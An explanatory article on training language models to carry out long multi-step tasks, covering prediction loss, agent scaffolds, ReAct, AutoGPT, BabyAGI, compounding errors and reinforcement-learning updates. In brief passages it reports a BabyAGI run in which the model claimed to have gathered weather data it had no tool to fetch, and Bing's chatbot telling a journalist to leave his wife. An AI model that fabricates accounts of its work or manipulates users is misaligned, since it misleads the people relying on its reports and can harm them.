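# Training language models to carry out long tasks, and what it changes in their use

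## What separates predicting text from carrying out a task?

A large language model is a neural network that takes in text and outputs a probability for every token (a word or a piece of one) that might come next. Developers first train it to predict the next token in an enormous collection of existing documents. They then train it further to answer questions, follow instructions and, increasingly, carry out jobs that take many steps, such as repairing a program or researching a question on the web. Until about 2024, developers used most of their computing power for the first stage, and anyone who wanted a model to do multi-step work had to write software that led it from one step to the next. Since then, developers have put a growing share into reinforcement learning (RL), in which a model attempts whole tasks and the training makes successful behaviour more likely.

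### The prediction loss

Next-token prediction needs no human labels, because every document supplies its own answers: the token that really came next. Van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues (2026), in the textbook *Agentic Large Language Models*, put the size of the collections at up to trillions of tokens. The score is a *loss*, a number that training pushes down. For a document $x$ of $|x|$ tokens, *Reinforcement Learning on Pre-Training Data* (2025) gives it as an average:

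$$L = -\frac{1}{|x|}\sum_{i=1}^{|x|}\log p(x_i \mid x_{<i})$$

Here $p(x_i \mid x_{<i})$ is the probability the model gave to the true token at position $i$, given all the tokens before it. The loss is the negative logarithm of this probability, averaged over all the tokens in the document.

In the sentence "The quick brown fox jumps over the lazy dog", a model given the text up to "fox" should assign the highest probability to "jumps". *Understanding Reinforcement Learning for Model Training, and future directions with GRAPE* (2025) works with a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens. An untrained model that spreads its probability evenly over them gives "jumps" a probability of 1 in 32,000. The loss is the negative natural logarithm of that probability, about 10.4. It drops to 4.6 if the model gives "jumps" a probability of 0.01, and to 0.1 at a probability of 0.9. Training slightly adjusts the model's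 parameters, the numbers inside the network, to lower the loss, and repeats this across the whole collection of text. A model that has had only this training is a *base model*.

The loss depends only on the probability the model gives to the token the author wrote. *Diversity or Precision?* (2025) shows this by recasting next-token prediction as a task with rewards. The true token earns $1/p$, where $p$ is the probability the model gave it, so a less expected token earns more. Every other token earns zero. If the text says the fox "jumps", then "leaps" earns the same zero as "carburettor". Over many documents this evens out, since in some of them the fox does leap. *Tracing LLM Behavior to the Training Data with Empirical Next-Token Distributions* (2026) points out that a flexible enough model reaches the lowest possible loss by reproducing how often each continuation follows in the training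 data. Whether a continuation would work as a command or a line of code affects the loss only to the extent that people tend to write things that work.

During this training, the model also always continues from the true text, a practice that van Duijn and colleagues call teacher forcing. If it predicts "sleeps" after "The quick brown fox", the next prediction still starts from "The quick brown fox jumps". In use there is no true text, so the model has to continue from what it has just produced.

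A base model continues documents, so it may respond to a question with five more questions, as in an exam paper. Developers correct this with *instruction tuning*, further training on instructions paired with good responses. The model is still trained to predict the next token, but on different text. Developers also train models on human preferences. In the usual method, described in Understanding AI's *Reinforcement learning, explained with a minimum of math and jargon* (2025), human raters pick the better of two responses, developers train a second model to predict those choices, and the second model's scores become the reward for training the first. This is already reinforcement learning, and it scores text that the model itself produced. But it often treats each response as a separate event (*Rethinking Agentic Reinforcement Learning In Large Language Models*, 2026), which is judged but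 doesn't affect what happens next.

### One small task, turn by turn

An *agent* is a model that repeatedly chooses an action and sees the result until a task ends. A language model cannot do this alone because it only outputs text. It needs a *scaffold*, the software that builds its prompts, runs its commands and tools, returns the results and stores its notes. Many sources from 2025 and 2026 call this software a "harness". Van Duijn and colleagues describe an agentic language model as a language model plus a harness.

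Anthropic's documentation for Claude Code, its programming agent, describes one small job from start to finish. A user types "Fix the failing tests in auth.ts", where auth.ts is a file of code and the tests are short programs that check whether it behaves correctly. The scaffold starts the loop by sending the model this request, some standing instructions and a list of the available tools.

| Turn | What the model produces | What the scaffold does |
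|---|---|---|
| 1 | A request to run the test command | Runs the tests and adds the output (three failures) to the prompt |
| 2 | Requests to read auth.ts and the file of tests | Opens both files and adds their contents to the prompt |
| 3 | An edit to auth.ts, then a request to run the tests again | Changes the file, runs the tests and adds the output (all three pass) |
| 4 | A sentence reporting that the bug is fixed, with no tool request | Ends the loop and passes the sentence to the user |

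Everything in the middle column is text, and the model never touches a file directly. In the Qwen3 family of models, as Wolfe explains in *Agentic RL*, the model outputs a special marker, then the name of a tool and its settings, then a closing marker that halts generation. The scaffold reads the request, carries it out and inserts the result as text between another pair of markers. The model receives this text as its observation of the outside world and continues generating from there.

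The model also keeps no running memory of the job between calls. Bolin (2026), in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, shows how OpenAI's coding agent handles this. Each new prompt contains the whole of the old one, with the latest tool request and its output added at the end. So when the model produces the edit in turn 3, it is working from a prompt that holds the original request, the three failures and both files. (Bolin counts everything from the user's request to the final message as a single turn, where Anthropic counts each pass through the loop. The machinery is the same.)

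A prompt that keeps growing will eventually exceed the model's *context window*, the largest number of tokens, input and output combined, that the model can take into account in one call. Four turns will rarely fill it, but Bolin points out that an agent might make hundreds of tool calls for one request. The scaffold then has to use *compaction*, replacing the long history with a shorter summary so that work can continue.

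In this example, the model determines the order of the steps. The scaffold's code doesn't tell it to read the files after running the tests, or to run the tests again after an edit. The scaffold can, however, end the run or block a step. Its operator can cap the number of turns, and a cap of two would have ended this run before the edit. The scaffold can also refuse a tool request. The refusal then goes back into the prompt as the result, and the model has to find another way or give up.

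### Scoring the consequences

RL is training by trial and error. It needs an *environment*, a simulated or real setting where the agent can act, with some way to score the result. For the job above, that could be a sealed-off copy of the code together with its tests. One complete attempt, from first action to final score, is a *rollout*. According to Wolfe, training alternates between generating a batch of scored rollouts with the current model and updating its parameters to make the better rollouts more likely and the worse ones less likely.

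The score can be as simple as 1 if the tests pass and 0 if they don't. A score given only for the final result is an *outcome reward*. Much of its appeal is that nobody has to write out the right sequence of commands. As van Duijn and colleagues remark, it is typically easier to see whether an output is good than to produce a good one. But a single number then has to score every decision in the rollout. Working out which decisions helped or hurt the result is the problem of *credit assignment*.

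Prediction loss and an outcome reward can rank two models in opposite orders. Suppose a programmer once fixed auth.ts with a one-line change, and that line is in the training data. A model that puts most of its probability on a different but equally good repair has a high loss on the line. A second model assigns high probability to every correct token except one, where it gives "less than" a higher probability than "greater than". Its average loss over the line is small, but its version would leave the tests failing. If the reward depends on passing the tests, only the first model's repair would earn it.

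A model trained with RL on tasks is still a next-token predictor. Prediction training has to come first because RL can only reinforce successes that actually occur, and a network with random parameters would never produce code that passes a test. The form of the output also stays the same. Wolfe notes that, at the lowest level, the agent's actions are still tokens sampled from the model's next-token distribution. In turn 1, the model generates the test command one token at a time, just as it would generate a sentence about a fox.

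When a model is trained on tasks, it learns from situations its own actions created, including bad ones, and the reward depends on what followed. Suppose that in one rollout the model skips reading the test file in turn 2 and guesses incorrectly what the tests require. The edit in turn 3 fails, the reward is 0, and the update makes both skipping the file and the bad edit less likely. Next-token prediction has no way to account for the fact that skipping the file led to the bad edit.

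Researchers dispute how much RL adds to what the base model could already do. *Tracing LLM Behavior to the Training Data with Empirical Next-Token Distributions* cites Yue and colleagues (2025) for the claim that the usual later stages of training mostly raise the chance of a useful output on the first try, and do not fundamentally extend the model's reasoning. Even if that is right, the higher chance makes a large practical difference, because a repair that turns up once in fifty attempts is little help to somebody who asks once. The claim is also about reasoning, so it does not settle what training on long chains of actions can add.

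### From 2023 to 2026

The first popular agents built on language models appeared in the spring of 2023. They relied on *prompt-stitching*, in which a scaffold guides a model through multi-step work by making each output part of the next prompt. AutoGPT and BabyAGI ran OpenAI's GPT-4 this way, and according to Understanding AI, most people had abandoned them by the end of the year.

The same account dates the change in training to 2024, when AI companies moved a growing share of their budgets from next-token prediction to the later stages, many of which use RL. That September, OpenAI released o1, a reasoning model that could produce hundreds or thousands of tokens of working before it answered. Raschka's *Components of A Coding Agent* defines a reasoning model as a language model optimised to write out intermediate reasoning and to check itself more. The second half of 2024 also brought the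 first programming tools that could finish multi-step assignments with some consistency. The timing suggests that RL was probably responsible for much of this progress, but commercial developers leave much of their training recipes unpublished, so outsiders cannot say how much of the gain came from RL and how much from better base models.

In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek published a recipe for its model R1, which used RL on mathematics and programming problems whose answers software can check. In much of this early work, the model gave a single response to a single prompt and received no tool results along the way. Training on many-turn tasks soon followed, and by September 2025 the survey *The Landscape of Agentic Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (2025) was defining it as a separate field. By mid-2026 GLM-5.2's developers, quoted by Wolfe, were describing rollouts so long that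 compaction had to split them into several pieces.

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, proposed a measure called the *time horizon* in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025). A model's time horizon is the length of task it can complete at a given success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human, not how long the model runs. For example, a model with a 50% horizon of two hours succeeds about half the time on tasks that take a human expert two hours. The paper put OpenAI's o3 at around 110 minutes and found that the horizon of the leading models had doubled roughly every seven months since 2019, perhaps faster since 2024.

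METR revised the measurement in November 2026, in a post by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), a second-hand account, reports that the update added much longer and more open-ended tasks, and that some capabilities were still growing exponentially. Models did worse on tasks where success takes judgement and no program can check it, which are also the tasks where RL is hardest to apply. When asked to design new evaluations for METR's researchers, the models produced none that the staff considered useful.

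## Why did early language models need their prompts stitched together?

Language models in 2022 and 2023 could usually write a sensible plan for a job, but they often lost track when they tried to follow one. Developers compensated by stitching prompts together with a scaffold, which is code that runs around the model. Three designs from those years differ in how much of the job they gave to the scaffold.

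### ReAct: one growing transcript

Yao, Zhao and colleagues (2022), in *ReAct*, left the parameters of PaLM-540B, a large Google model, untouched and worked only on its prompt. One of their tests was HotpotQA, a set of questions that each need facts from two or more Wikipedia passages. A run went like this:

1. The researchers filled the start of the prompt with six solved questions, each with a hand-written record of thoughts, actions and results. The new question came last.
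2. The model wrote a *thought*, such as a note on what to look up, and then an action. It could search for an article, find a phrase in the article, or finish with an answer.
3. The scaffold ran the action and added the result to the prompt. A successful search returned the first five sentences of an article.
4. The model continued from the longer prompt with another thought and another action, until it gave an answer or reached a cap of seven steps.

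Yao and colleagues write the context before step $t$ as $c_t = (o_1, a_1, \dots, a_{t-1}, o_t)$, where each $a$ is an action and each $o$ is an observation from outside the model. An ordinary action brings a new observation, but a thought $\hat{a}_t$ is only added to the context, so that $c_{t+1} = (c_t, \hat{a}_t)$. A thought can therefore help only by changing the text from which the model continues.

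The team ran three more tests. In Fever, the model has to judge whether Wikipedia supports a claim. ALFWorld is a text game set in a simulated household, where finding an object and using it can take more than 50 steps. WebShop is a simulated online shop with 1.18 million products, where the agent has to buy one that fits a description. The table gives success rates in percent. For ALFWorld, it shows the best of several prompts or trials.

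| Method | HotpotQA | Fever | ALFWorld | WebShop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer directly | 28.7 | 57.1 | – | – |
| Thoughts only | 29.4 | 56.3 | – | – |
| Actions only | 25.7 | 58.9 | 45 | 30.1 |
| Thoughts and actions (ReAct) | 27.4 | 60.9 | 71 | 40.0 |
| Best system in the comparison trained for the task | 67.5 | 89.5 | 37 | 29.1 |

ReAct did little for question answering. On HotpotQA it scored slightly below plain reasoning with no search at all, and specialised systems were far ahead of both. The gains came in the interactive tasks. Without thoughts, the model failed to break the goal into parts or lost track of the room, and in one game it kept acting as if a sink held a pepper shaker that wasn't there. (Expert humans reached 59.6% in WebShop, so ReAct was still well short of them.)

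Yao and colleagues also read 50 of ReAct's wrong answers on HotpotQA. They attributed 47% to faulty reasoning, which often involved the model repeating its previous thoughts and actions in a loop. Another 23% followed a search that returned nothing useful, after which the model had trouble recovering, even though some of the solved examples showed how to reword a failed search.

Later work disputes why the method helped. *On the Brittle Foundations of ReAct Prompting for Agentic Large Language Models* (2024) reports that the gains depended on how closely the solved examples resembled the new problem, not on alternating thoughts with actions or on the content of the thoughts. In its tests, even trivial changes to the examples, such as swapping in synonyms, hurt performance. The original ALFWorld results already suggest some fragility, since success ranged from 48% to 71% across six prompts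 that differed only in the choice and order of their solved examples.

### AutoGPT and BabyAGI: software that writes the next prompt

ReAct was a research method with short runs and a few actions. AutoGPT, which Toran Bruce Richards released on 30 March 2023, was meant to pursue almost any goal on its own. The user gave it a role and up to five goals, and the scaffold then called GPT-4 repeatedly.

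*AutoGPT's Prompt* (2023) reproduces part of the prompt that the scaffold sent to GPT-4. It included a slot for "events from your past", which the software filled from stored records, and ended with an instruction to pick the next command. GPT-4 had to reply in a fixed form, giving its thoughts and the name and settings of a command. The thoughts had separate fields for reasoning, a bulleted long-term plan, self-criticism and a summary for the user. The software ran the command and put the result into the next prompt. In a run that a user posted to OpenAI's forum as *Dissecting Auto-GPT's prompt*, one command returned a list of roses and their meanings. GPT-4 then wrote that it had learned about flowers and that the next step in its plan was to draft story ideas from them.

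The model's limited memory was a particular problem. In the version copied by LangChain (a company whose software library many developers used to build agents), AutoGPT's standing instructions told the model that its short-term memory was limited to about 4,000 words and that it should save important information to files immediately. The scaffold provided the files, but the model had to decide what to save before the information dropped out of the prompt.

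BabyAGI gave the software more control over the order of work. Its creator, Yohei Nakajima, was an investor and not primarily a programmer, and according to Fortune (2023) his original version did not actually carry out its responses. Other developers soon added that. LangChain's *BabyAGI User Guide* prints the code of one reimplementation, which uses three separate prompts in a loop:

1. The scaffold takes the first task off a list and sends it to the model, together with the overall objective and the names of up to five earlier tasks. The model's reply counts as the result.
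2. The scaffold stores the result in a database.
3. A second prompt contains the objective, the latest result and the unfinished tasks, and asks the model for new tasks.
4. A third prompt asks the model to reorder the list without removing anything. The loop then starts again.

The guide includes a sample run with the objective of writing a weather report for San Francisco. The first task was to make a to-do list, and the model produced a reasonable one. The next task was to gather the expected temperatures. The model had no tool to look anything up, but it replied that it had gathered the data and gave a range of 55 to 68 degrees Fahrenheit. One task later, it gave the range as 60 to 70. The list of remaining tasks grew from five to nine, and the run stopped at its cap of three rounds without producing a report.

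The scaffold caused some of this. The code stores each result but puts only the names of earlier tasks into the execution prompt, so the model could not see its first temperature range when it gave the second. The reordering prompt also forbids removing tasks, so the list can shrink only if the model adds fewer than one task per round.

The three designs divide the work of an agent as follows.

| Job | ReAct | AutoGPT | BabyAGI |
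|---|---|---|---|
| Holding the goal | The question stays in the transcript | The scaffold repeats the user's goals | The scaffold puts the objective into all three prompts |
| Remembering | The transcript holds everything so far | The scaffold retrieves past events; the model saves files | The scaffold keeps a task list and a database |
| Planning | The model writes thoughts | The model fills in a plan field | Two prompts create and reorder tasks |
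| Checking | The model reads the result of each action | The model fills in a criticism field and reads command results | No separate step |

The software helped substantially with keeping track of the goal and remembering, but for planning and checking it mostly provided an empty field for the model to fill. The same model that had just made a mistake therefore had to criticise it, often with no new information.

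Both 2023 systems failed in much the same way. Understanding AI reports that GPT-4 usually came up with a sensible list of tasks and could sometimes complete single items, but it might make a small early mistake, fail to correct it and become more and more confused. One early reviewer complained that BabyAGI kept rewriting its first task instead of moving on to the second. AutoGPT's users also found it endlessly retrying the same subtask.

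### Training on finished work

In the essay *Process vs. Product*, Steve Newman blames the training text, because books and programs are finished products. He writes that GPT-4's data probably included the Sherlock Holmes stories but nothing about how Arthur Conan Doyle devised the plots, and that it included working code without the debugging behind it. He adds that schools teach long multiplication by showing children a procedure and having them practise it, whereas a language model mostly gets examples of correct answers. GPT-4 failed to multiply 3,523 by 5,573 in all ten attempts.

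Newman uses the same point to explain why AutoGPT and similar tools disappointed. Someone writing a textbook does more than add the next word. They might realise halfway through a chapter that it depends on an idea planned for later, and go back to change the outline. A scaffold that fixes the outline and then requests one chapter at a time has no good way to handle this. A developer could try to cover every contingency in the prompt, including which concepts earlier chapters introduced, what later chapters need and what to do if something is missing. But people rarely write instructions like that, so Newman doubted that a model trained on ordinary text would follow them well.

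This claim is too strong if it covers all training text. The web also has records of process, such as bug reports, forum threads in which people try three fixes before one works, and worked solutions to homework, though these are far rarer than finished text and usually tidied up. Newman himself describes a Google tool trained on the sequence of edits that programmers made. Starting from a blank file, it wrote a working skeleton and then added features one by one, as a developer might. So imitation can teach a process if the data contains it, but the Google tool's data did not include the thinking programmers did between edits.

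The ReAct experiments include something close to a test of this. When Yao and colleagues only prompted smaller versions of PaLM, with 8 and 62 billion parameters, ReAct was the worst of the four methods they compared on HotpotQA. After they trained the models on 3,000 complete ReAct runs, including all the thoughts, actions and observations, it became the best. The trained 8-billion-parameter model beat every prompting method on the 62-billion one, and the trained 62-billion model beat every prompting method on the 540-billion one. That is a large effect from a small amount of data about process. However, the researchers had kept only runs that ended in a correct answer, so the experiment can't separate the effect of learning from the process from the effect of selecting successful attempts.

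Newman also predicted that language models would prove a side track. He doubted that they would come to talk themselves through long tasks, and thought that doing so would take training on each kind of task. Reasoning models such as o1 have since done much of what he doubted, after roughly the kind of training he said was missing.

### Drifting away from the data

Even a perfect record of an expert at work can leave out something a learner needs, because experts seldom make the mistakes that learners do. Stephane Ross encountered this problem around 2009, as a graduate student at Carnegie Mellon University. According to Understanding AI, he recorded himself playing SuperTuxKart, a racing game, and trained a neural network to predict which buttons he would press. The network drove correctly for a few seconds and then drifted off the track.

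Ross was a good driver, so nearly all his data came from the middle of the road. When the network strayed a little, it reached a position with few examples to imitate, which made another mistake more likely, and that mistake took it further out. Ross and his adviser Drew Bagnell showed how badly this can end. Suppose an imitator makes an error with probability at most $\varepsilon$ per step as long as it stays in situations the expert visited. In the worst case, its first error takes it somewhere unfamiliar and it gets every remaining step wrong. For a task of $T$ steps, an error at step 1 costs $T$ bad steps, an error at step 2 costs $T-1$, and so on. The expected number of bad steps is then at most

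$$\varepsilon T + \varepsilon (T-1) + \dots + \varepsilon = \frac{\varepsilon\,T(T+1)}{2}$$

This bound on the expected number of bad steps grows with the square of the task's length. Ross and Bagnell's bound is usually written in the slightly looser form $\varepsilon T^2$. With one error per thousand steps, a task of 100 steps has up to about 5 bad steps on average, and a task of 200 steps has up to about 20. If the imitator can get back on course within three steps of any error, the expected number is at most about $3\varepsilon T$, or 0.3 bad steps for the shorter task and 0.6 for the longer one. Most of the damage therefore comes from failing to recover from errors rather than from the errors themselves.

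A method called DAgger fixed this. Ross let the network drive while he pressed the buttons he would have pressed in its position. If the car was heading off the road, he steered back towards the centre. He added these corrections to the data, retrained the network and repeated this for the next lap. The car stayed on the track after a few laps of training with DAgger, whereas with ordinary imitation it kept drifting off even after many.

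The parallel with language models is close. During next-token prediction training, a model always continues from the true text, so it gets almost no practice continuing from its own mistakes. Understanding AI applies this explanation to AutoGPT and BabyAGI, and to a two-hour conversation in February 2023 in which Microsoft's Bing chatbot told the journalist Kevin Roose to leave his wife. Few documents contain anything like that conversation, and the longer it went on, the less similar text the model had to draw on. Microsoft responded by limiting chats to five rounds.

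That reading is plausible, but nobody tested it on the Bing conversation, and the squared bound is only an upper limit. A language model's training data is also much more varied than a recording of one man driving laps of a racetrack. It includes people admitting mistakes and fixing them, so a model that has gone wrong isn't always in a situation unlike any in its training data. How often it recovers has to be measured. DAgger doesn't scale to language models, because there aren't enough people to correct every mistake a model could make in every kind of task. Developers needed automatic feedback, so they turned to reinforcement learning.

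### The arithmetic of small errors

A simpler argument does without drift altogether. Suppose a model gets each step right with the same probability $p$, whatever happened before, and a single error ruins the task. The probability of completing $H$ steps is then $p^H$. To find the length at which success falls to some rate $s$, set the two equal and take logarithms:

$$p^H = s \quad\Rightarrow\quad H \ln p = \ln s \quad\Rightarrow\quad H = \frac{\ln s}{\ln p}$$

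For $s = 0.5$ and $p = 0.99$, this gives $-0.693 / -0.01005$, or about 69 steps.

| Accuracy per step | Steps at 50% success | Steps at 90% success |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 7 | 1 |
| 99% | 69 | 10 |
| 99.9% | 693 | 105 |
| 99.99% | 6,931 | 1,054 |

A model that gets each step right 99 times out of 100 is dependable on a ten-step job, but it fails half the time on a job of 69 steps. If GPT-4 behaved roughly this way inside AutoGPT, a whole run could fail without any single step looking bad.

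The formula comes from *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025), which credits similar assumptions to Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist. LeCun used this reasoning in a 2023 debate, with a slide titled "Autoregressive LLMs are Doomed". (An autoregressive model produces each token from those before it.) For any $p$ below 1, $p^H$ approaches zero as $H$ grows, so a long enough output is almost certain to contain a fatal error.

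But this conclusion needs all three assumptions, and each of them is doubtful for real tasks:

- **Constant accuracy.** Steps differ a lot in difficulty. Most of the tokens in a program are close to forced, and a few decisions carry most of the risk. Adding more easy steps makes a task longer without making it much harder.
- **Independent errors.** Imagine a model that is hopeless at one task in ten and flawless at the rest. Averaged over tasks, its accuracy is 90% at every step, and the formula gives it a horizon of 7 steps. In fact it completes 90% of tasks of any length.
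- **No self-correction.** In many jobs an error is visible and reversible. A programmer's agent that breaks something can run the tests, read the failure and change the code back. If a model with 99% accuracy catches and undoes nine out of ten of its errors, only one step in a thousand does lasting damage, and its horizon goes from 69 steps to 693.

The same equation also supports a more optimistic reading. When $p$ is close to 1, the 50% horizon is approximately $0.693/(1-p)$, so halving the error rate doubles the horizon. Going from 99% to 99.5% would barely change the score on a test of single steps, but it doubles the horizon to about 138 steps. Sinha and colleagues use this to argue that steady exponential growth in time horizons, like the seven-month doubling that METR measured, is compatible with shrinking gains in per-step accuracy. LeCun's argument would need $p$ to stop improving,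 and the formula doesn't imply that it will.

### Errors that lead to more errors

Sinha and colleagues built a task to test whether accuracy per step stays constant, as the formula assumes. They kept the task simple enough that a failure was unlikely to come from poor planning or missing knowledge.

The model receives a dictionary of 100 common five-letter words, each paired with a whole number between −99 and 99. In every turn it gets one or more words and has to look up their values and add them to a running total. The model only has to carry out the steps, because the words give it the plan and the dictionary gives it all the knowledge it needs. In the main experiment the models got one word per turn and had to answer without writing out any working. The researchers ran 100 samples each on Qwen3 models of 4 to 32 billion parameters and Gemma3 models of 4 to 27 billion.

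All but the two smallest models were nearly perfect on the first turn. Yet even the best, Qwen3-32B, had a less than even chance of completing 15 turns without an error. With a constant accuracy of 99% per turn, its chance would not have fallen below even until turn 69. Accuracy per turn fell as the task went on, so the assumption of a constant $p$ was too optimistic. The models could look up values or add pairs of numbers almost without error when each was the only task, but they made mistakes when they had to combine these steps while keeping a running total.

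There were two likely causes. A longer prompt might make every answer less reliable, whatever the prompt contains, or the models might be reacting to their own earlier mistakes, which the researchers call *self-conditioning*. To separate the two, the researchers replaced the model's past answers with artificial ones in the same format, controlled the share that were wrong, and measured accuracy at turn 100. If length were the only problem, accuracy would be the same whatever the share of wrong answers.

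Both causes lowered accuracy. Even when all the earlier answers were correct, accuracy at turn 100 was below its starting value, which is the effect of length. It fell further as the researchers injected more errors into the history. This fits how next-token prediction trains a model, since a document with many wrong sums is likely to continue with another wrong sum.

A larger model fixed only the first problem. DeepSeek-V3, Kimi K2 and a Qwen3 model of 235 billion parameters were nearly perfect at turn 100 when their history was correct, but they became less accurate as the share of errors in it rose. In these experiments the larger models were, if anything, more susceptible to this effect. One suggested explanation is that larger models are better at picking up patterns from the prompt, which helps them learn from solved examples but may also lead them to continue a run of mistakes.

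They then tried several ways around the problem. Telling models to re-check their earlier total at each turn gave mixed results, because the checks used up the context window and some models made new errors while checking. Getting Gemma3 models to write out their working did not remove the effect either. Deleting old turns from the prompt did help, because it left the model with fewer of its own mistakes to continue from. A scaffold does this kind of trimming, and it worked here because a running total depends only on the latest value. It would do more harm to an agent halfway through repairing a program, which needs to keep track of its earlier edits.

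Models trained with RL to reason before they answer, which the paper calls "thinking" models, did not show this effect. With thinking switched on, the Qwen3 models were as accurate at turn 100 when all their earlier answers were wrong as when all were correct. Sinha and colleagues suggest that RL may have shifted the models away from continuing the text and towards getting the task right, or that each turn may get a fresh start because the setup removes the reasoning from earlier turns. They read some of the reasoning and found that the models did not refer back to their earlier answers. Every word and value was still in the prompt, so a model could ignore those answers and recalculate the total from scratch. The result may not carry over to tasks where reasoning afresh can't undo a mistake, such as when an agent has deleted the wrong file.

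Thinking also increased the amount of work a model could do in a single turn. The researchers measured this by finding the largest number of words a model could add up at once with at least 80% accuracy. DeepSeek-V3, answering directly, failed at even four. DeepSeek-R1, its thinking version, managed over 100. Among other 2025 models, Gemini 2.5 Pro reached 120 steps, Grok 4 reached 384, Claude 4 Sonnet 432 and GPT-5 2,176. By the compounding formula, R1's result corresponds to an accuracy of about 99.8% per step and GPT-5's to about 99.99%, a difference that few short tests would detect.

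Comparing V3 with R1 is more informative than the overall ranking, since the two are closely related and the companies behind the other models publish little about their training. But adding up numbers is a narrow test. A network could in principle learn to add a whole list in parallel, without intermediate steps, so the researchers repeated the single-turn test with matrix multiplication, which is harder to do that way. The pattern was the same, and no model could multiply even two matrices without writing out its working.

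Sinha and colleagues also looked for self-conditioning in more realistic tasks, using failed agent runs that other researchers had already annotated. They judged that something like it appeared in about 20% of the failures on GAIA, a benchmark for general assistants, 33% on WebShop and 48% on ALFWorld. This is much weaker evidence than the injected errors, because they relied on reading logs, without controlling for what else went wrong. One WebShop agent kept rewording its search and paging through irrelevant results, much like the loops that Yao and colleagues saw in 2022. Yao and colleagues suspected that the loops came from their decoding method, which always chose the most probable next token. That may have contributed, but the decline in the running-sum task appeared with and without this method.

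### What prediction had already taught

All four explanations are about what models lacked, but the scaffolds of 2022 and 2023 worked some of the time, which required some ability in the model itself. *The Agency Overhang*, a post written when AutoGPT was new, argues that language models had a good deal of latent planning ability although nobody had trained them as planners. Scaffolding could draw it out by splitting planning and execution into parts, such as reading from memory and judging whether the last action had worked. The post calls this dangerous because better software or a little more training might quickly turn a harmless model into a capable agent, and a safety test of the model alone would miss this potential.

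ReAct is good evidence that the model already had the ability. The system it beat in ALFWorld had trained on 100,000 expert runs for each type of task, while PaLM had two solved examples in its prompt and no change to its parameters. In WebShop, PaLM matched systems trained on the task with a single example, even without writing out thoughts. One or two examples can't teach a model what a desk lamp is for or where people keep one, so it must have learned that from predicting text.

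*On the Brittle Foundations of ReAct Prompting for Agentic Large Language Models* gives a reason to be careful about calling this planning. If the examples have to closely resemble the new problem, the model may largely be filling in a template. That objection doesn't apply to BabyAGI, whose three prompts contained no solved tasks. GPT-4 still produced reasonable to-do lists for goals as different as planning a week of meals and building a piece of software. It had presumably learned to do this from recipes, project plans and other text that lists steps in order.

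But writing a plan and carrying it out are separate abilities. In the running-sum experiment, the models had a perfect plan and still failed. A scaffold could supply the next item on the list and bring back an old note, but it couldn't make the model more accurate at each step or stop it from building on an unnoticed mistake. One reader of *The Agency Overhang* expected that a context window a few times longer, plus some small refinements, would make AutoGPT a good planner. Sinha and colleagues' evidence suggests that a longer window would have helped with forgetting but not with self-conditioning.

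In early 2024, the software company StackBlitz tried to build a tool that would write whole applications from a single request. The models of the time could not produce accurate enough code, according to the company's chief executive, Eric Simons, quoted in Understanding AI. In the middle of that year, the developers tried a new generation of models and decided they could now build the product, which became Bolt.new.

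## How is a model trained to act over many steps?

Reinforcement learning replaces DAgger's human corrections with an automatic score. The main difficulties are using that one score to adjust billions of parameters and finding enough tasks that software can score correctly.

### The task as a decision process

Researchers describe a task of many steps as a *partially observable decision process*. Xu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Evolution of Tool Use in LLM Agents*, set out a version for agents with tools. For the agent that repaired auth.ts, the parts would be:

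- **State** ($s_t$): everything that is true of the environment at step $t$, such as the contents of every file and the version of every installed package.
- **Observation** ($o_t$): the part of the state that reaches the model as text, such as the output of the tests.
- **Action** ($a_t$): a tool request with its settings, or the decision to finish with an answer. The environment carries out a request, returns the result and moves to a new state.
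- **Reward** ($R(\tau)$): the score for the whole rollout, which the formulas call $\tau$.

The process is only partially observable because the model never receives the state itself. Three failing tests could come from a wrong comparison in auth.ts or from an outdated package, and the test output might look the same either way. The model therefore has to choose each action $a_t$ based on the history $h_t$, which consists of the request and all the actions and results so far. The rule for choosing is the *policy*, written $\pi_\theta(a_t \mid h_t)$, which here is the language model with parameters $\theta$.

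The aim of training is to raise the average reward over the rollouts that the model produces:

$$J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{\tau \sim \pi_\theta}[R(\tau)]$$

Xu and colleagues also subtract a penalty for things like delay, fees and risk. Without this penalty, a repair that took 400 commands would score as high as one that took four.

### From a score to an update

In next-token prediction, a computer can work out exactly how a small change to each parameter would change the loss. It can't do this for a test result, because the test program isn't part of the network. The *policy gradient* gets around the problem by adjusting the probabilities of the model's choices instead:

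$$\nabla_\theta J = \mathbb{E}\left[A(\tau)\sum_{i \in M}\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(x_i \mid x_{<i})\right]$$

$M$ is the set of tokens in the rollout that the model wrote. For each one, the gradient $\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta$ gives the change to the parameters that would make the token more likely. The formula multiplies that change by the *advantage* $A(\tau)$, a measure of how much better the rollout did than expected, so these tokens become more likely if the advantage is positive and less likely if it is negative.

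RL training is similar to next-token prediction, which also raises the log-probability of tokens. But next-token prediction gives the same positive weight to every token of text written by people, while RL trains on text the model wrote and weights its tokens according to the outcome.

The sum leaves out everything the scaffold inserted, such as file contents and error messages. This follows from the probability of a rollout, which is a product of two kinds of factors:

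$$p_\theta(\tau) = \prod_{i \in M}\pi_\theta(x_i \mid x_{<i}) \times \prod_{j \in E}P(x_j \mid \text{state, action})$$

$E$ is the set of tokens that came from the environment. Taking the logarithm turns the product into a sum, and the second group of terms doesn't contain $\theta$. Changing the model's parameters can't change how the test program responds to a given command, so those terms have a gradient of zero. In practice, developers *mask* the tool outputs by multiplying each token's contribution by zero. *Reinforcement Learning for Long-Horizon Interactive LLM Agents* (Chen et al., 2025) derives the same restriction for an agent that works by writing code.

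Without the mask, a successful rollout would train the model to predict test output, and a model good at this might write the output itself instead of running the tests. A failed rollout would also lower the probability the model gives to the true contents of a file. The masked text still affects learning, because the model wrote all its later tokens with that text in its prompt.

### One update with four rollouts

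To calculate an advantage, the training software needs something to compare the score with. In *group relative policy optimization* (GRPO), the comparison is with other attempts at the same task. All rollouts in a group start from the same state, as *ROSE* (2026) describes, so differences in score come from what the model did and from chance. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *RAGEN*, give the formula for a group of $G$ rollouts:

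$$\hat{A}_i = \frac{R_i - \text{mean}(R_1,\dots,R_G)}{\text{std}(R_1,\dots,R_G)}$$

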